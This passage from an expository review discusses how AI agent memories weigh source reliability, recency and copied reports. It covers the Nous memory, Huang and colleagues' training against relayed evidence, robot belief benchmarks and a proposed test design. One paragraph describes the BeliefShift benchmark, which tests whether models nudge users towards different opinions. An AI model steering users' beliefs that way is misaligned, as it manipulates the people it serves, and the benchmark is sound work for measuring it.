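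The findings matter more for a program that has to predict what its users believe. Vasileiou and colleagues recommend that such programs allow for revisions that follow an explanation. A manager who wants an accurate inventory has reason to copy the way people revise only if it leads to correct entries.

### Memories that weigh reliability

Tests of agent memory usually have correct answers. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* presents Nous, a memory that stores a probability for each possible value of an attribute, such as a person's employer. If a claim has reliability *r*, Nous multiplies the probability of the claimed value by *r* and the probability of each other value by an equal share of 1 − *r*. It then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

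The first test used invented sequences of claims about one attribute and scored how often each method picked the current true value. When every claim was assigned the same reliability, Bayesian updating scored 67.1 out of 100, while keeping the latest value scored 73.5. When the assigned reliabilities matched how trustworthy the sources were, Bayesian updating scored 100, compared with 74.3 for keeping the latest value and 48.2 for keeping the most frequent one.

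According to the paper, the first result occurs because Nous, with a fixed reliability, largely follows repeated or recent claims. Bayes' rule alone would not favour recent claims, because the order of reports does not affect its result if the true value cannot change. Nous favours them partly because it gives a new value a starting probability of about 1%, however many reports supported the old one. If claims are 99% reliable, a single report then makes the two values almost equally probable, even if a hundred earlier reports supported the old one.

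The second test used 60 invented scenarios in which people made both true and false statements about an attribute. A language model followed fixed guidelines to estimate each claim's reliability from its wording, without access to the true answers. Words such as "maybe" or "I think" lowered the estimate, while "actually" or "confirmed" raised it. The estimates averaged 0.95 for confident statements and 0.23 for hedged ones.

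| Scenario | Latest value | Most frequent value | Language model reading every statement | Nous with these reliabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable value, some false claims | 42% | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| Conflict between more and less reliable claims | 25% | 0% | 83% | 100% |
| Clean change | 100% | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Recent change | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| True claims hedged, false ones confident | 42% | 50% | 17% | 0% |

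The percentages are consistent with twelve scenarios of each kind, so Nous led the language model by five of 48 scenarios in the top four rows. In the two rows about change, keeping the latest value was always correct, so reliability helped only in the first two rows, where a memory that always kept the latest claim could store a false or weak one.

The bottom row tests what happens when wording misleads. In the other four rows, confident wording goes with truth because the author built the scenarios that way. The paper therefore calls the result a proof of mechanism and makes no claim about natural dialogue. It also leaves open whether the results hold with other language models.

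Weighing reliability did not help on LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations. On 385 questions from three of the conversations, the Bayesian version scored 69.6 and the latest-value version 72.5 when a language model graded the answers. Measured by word overlap, the scores were 36.8 and 36.3. According to the paper, speakers in these conversations rarely contradict each other with unreliable claims, so the latest statement is usually enough.

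Nous can also make old beliefs less certain by moving their probabilities towards an even split as time passes. With two offices, this is the same calculation as the manager's for the chance that the table has moved. Keeping 96% of the distance from an even split each month is equivalent to a 2% monthly chance of a switch. The LoCoMo test never triggered this feature, and the paper reports no evidence for or against it. The study therefore supports weighing reliability but does not test how quickly a reliable report should lose its force.

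*BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) studies real changes in the opinions of an AI agent's users. It uses 2,400 series of conversations, each lasting 10 to 50 sessions. Sometimes a user changes an opinion because of new evidence, and sometimes the conversation tests whether the model will nudge the user towards a different view. The study tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old. Models that adapted strongly to the user were poor at resisting drift, while those that kept to the facts missed genuine changes of mind. Recognising a real change was therefore difficult even when sources did not differ in reliability.

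### Copies and new observations

Huang and colleagues tested whether language models can use information about where reports came from. Each prompt contained a yes-or-no question, the sources' past records and a set of reports, each identified as a new observation or a repeat of an earlier one. The researchers wrote 14 versions of every case so they could add copies or new observations and leave the rest unchanged.

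Researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, on 4,000 cases. In ordinary training, they gave a model the correct probability for seven versions of each case. Their own method also penalised a model if its answer shifted when only copies were added, or if copies changed its response to new evidence.

| Measure | Qwen, ordinary training | Qwen, new method | Phi, ordinary training | Phi, new method |
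|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in log-odds after eight relays (should be 0) | 1.01 | 0.09 | 1.11 | 0.12 |
| Error in the response to new evidence | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Sensitivity to whether a report is a copy or new (should be 1) | 0.03 | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.77 |

A shift of 1 in log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7, as would a new report from a source that is right 73% of the time. After ordinary training, the models therefore treated eight relays of old evidence roughly like one new report from such a source. Their near-zero sensitivity shows that they almost ignored whether a report was new or a copy, although the prompt stated which it was.

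The new method also trained on 13 versions of each case instead of seven, which may account for part of the improvement. Huang and colleagues assume that the information about copying is correct and that the answer never changes. Their results support counting distinct observations instead of reports, but do not show whether newer observations deserve more weight.

A low reliability rating can also protect a memory from repeated false claims. In a simulation from *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, 50 false claims from a source rated 0.2 never overturned a belief that rested on four trusted claims. When a belief has only two possible values, a claim from a source rated below 0.5 counts as evidence against itself, so repeating it cannot make it more credible. The same rule can block true corrections. When a correct source was rated only 0.3, accuracy on the contradiction scenarios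 fell from 100% to 54% on average.

### Shared beliefs among robots

The benchmark by Bezerra and Yamazaki covers both time and source reliability. In each of its 350 invented scenarios, a program judges from reports how likely it is that an object, such as a gauge, is in a normal state. The scenarios are of seven kinds, 50 of each, including late reports about an earlier state and sources of unequal reliability. After every report, the researchers compared the program's probabilities with those from their own formula, scoring a perfect match as 1.

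Keeping only the latest observation scored 0.603, while weighting reports by recency scored 0.691 and weighting them by source reliability scored 0.700. Both weighting methods made about 86% of the necessary revisions. But when the counterevidence was weak, reliability weighting always kept the existing belief, while recency weighting kept it only 67% of the time.

Bezerra and Yamazaki warn that reliability ranked first because of how they defined the correct answers. Their formula uses each source's reliability and lets a report count in full as long as it concerns the current state. The ranking is therefore not independent evidence that reliability matters more than recency.

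They also removed information from the prompts of one language model, Qwen-7B. Without event and arrival times, its accuracy on late reports changed by only 0.3 percentage points. This is weak evidence about the value of dates, because the prompts still showed which state each report described. In the scenarios about reliability, removing the sources and their reliability raised the share of exactly right answers by 20 percentage points, but moved the model's probabilities slightly further from the correct ones. The model may have been using the reliability figures badly, but this is unclear because one measure improved while the other worsened.

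All four language models in the study were small, with between 1.5 and 12 billion parameters, and larger ones might use this information better.

### What a decisive test would need

A simulated building would allow a fairer comparison of recency and reliability. The researchers would set how often each table moves and how accurate each source is, and they would vary the time between reports. Suppose again that the old source is 95% accurate, the new one is 70% accurate and a table has a 2% chance of switching offices each month. The methods should then perform as follows:

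| Time between the two sightings | Always trust the newer sighting | Always trust the more accurate source | Use the two-report rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 70% | 95% | 95% |
| 1 year | 70% | 78% | 78% |
| 3 years | 70% | 60% | 70% |

A test with only short gaps between reports would favour trusting the more reliable source, and one with only long gaps would favour trusting the more recent report. The test must therefore include gaps on both sides of the point where the better choice changes. To find that point, its designers must know how often the facts change and how accurate each source is.

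Some reports should also arrive out of order. If the older sighting in the bottom row arrived last, a program that used the latest arrival would be right 60% of the time, while one that used the dates of the sightings would still be right 70% of the time. Adding copies of reports, some labelled as copies and some not, would show whether a program can recognise repeated evidence without help.

To distinguish revision from update, the test should cover where the table was on 1 March as well as where it is now. Participants should also be free to reject the latest report, which neither Elio and Pelletier nor Vasileiou and colleagues allowed.

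In a second round, the researchers would hide the rates and accuracies, so people and programs would have to estimate them from earlier reports. A simulation still could not show how often tables move or clerks make mistakes in real buildings. Measuring that would take real records, including repeated checks of the same moment and later checks against the truth.
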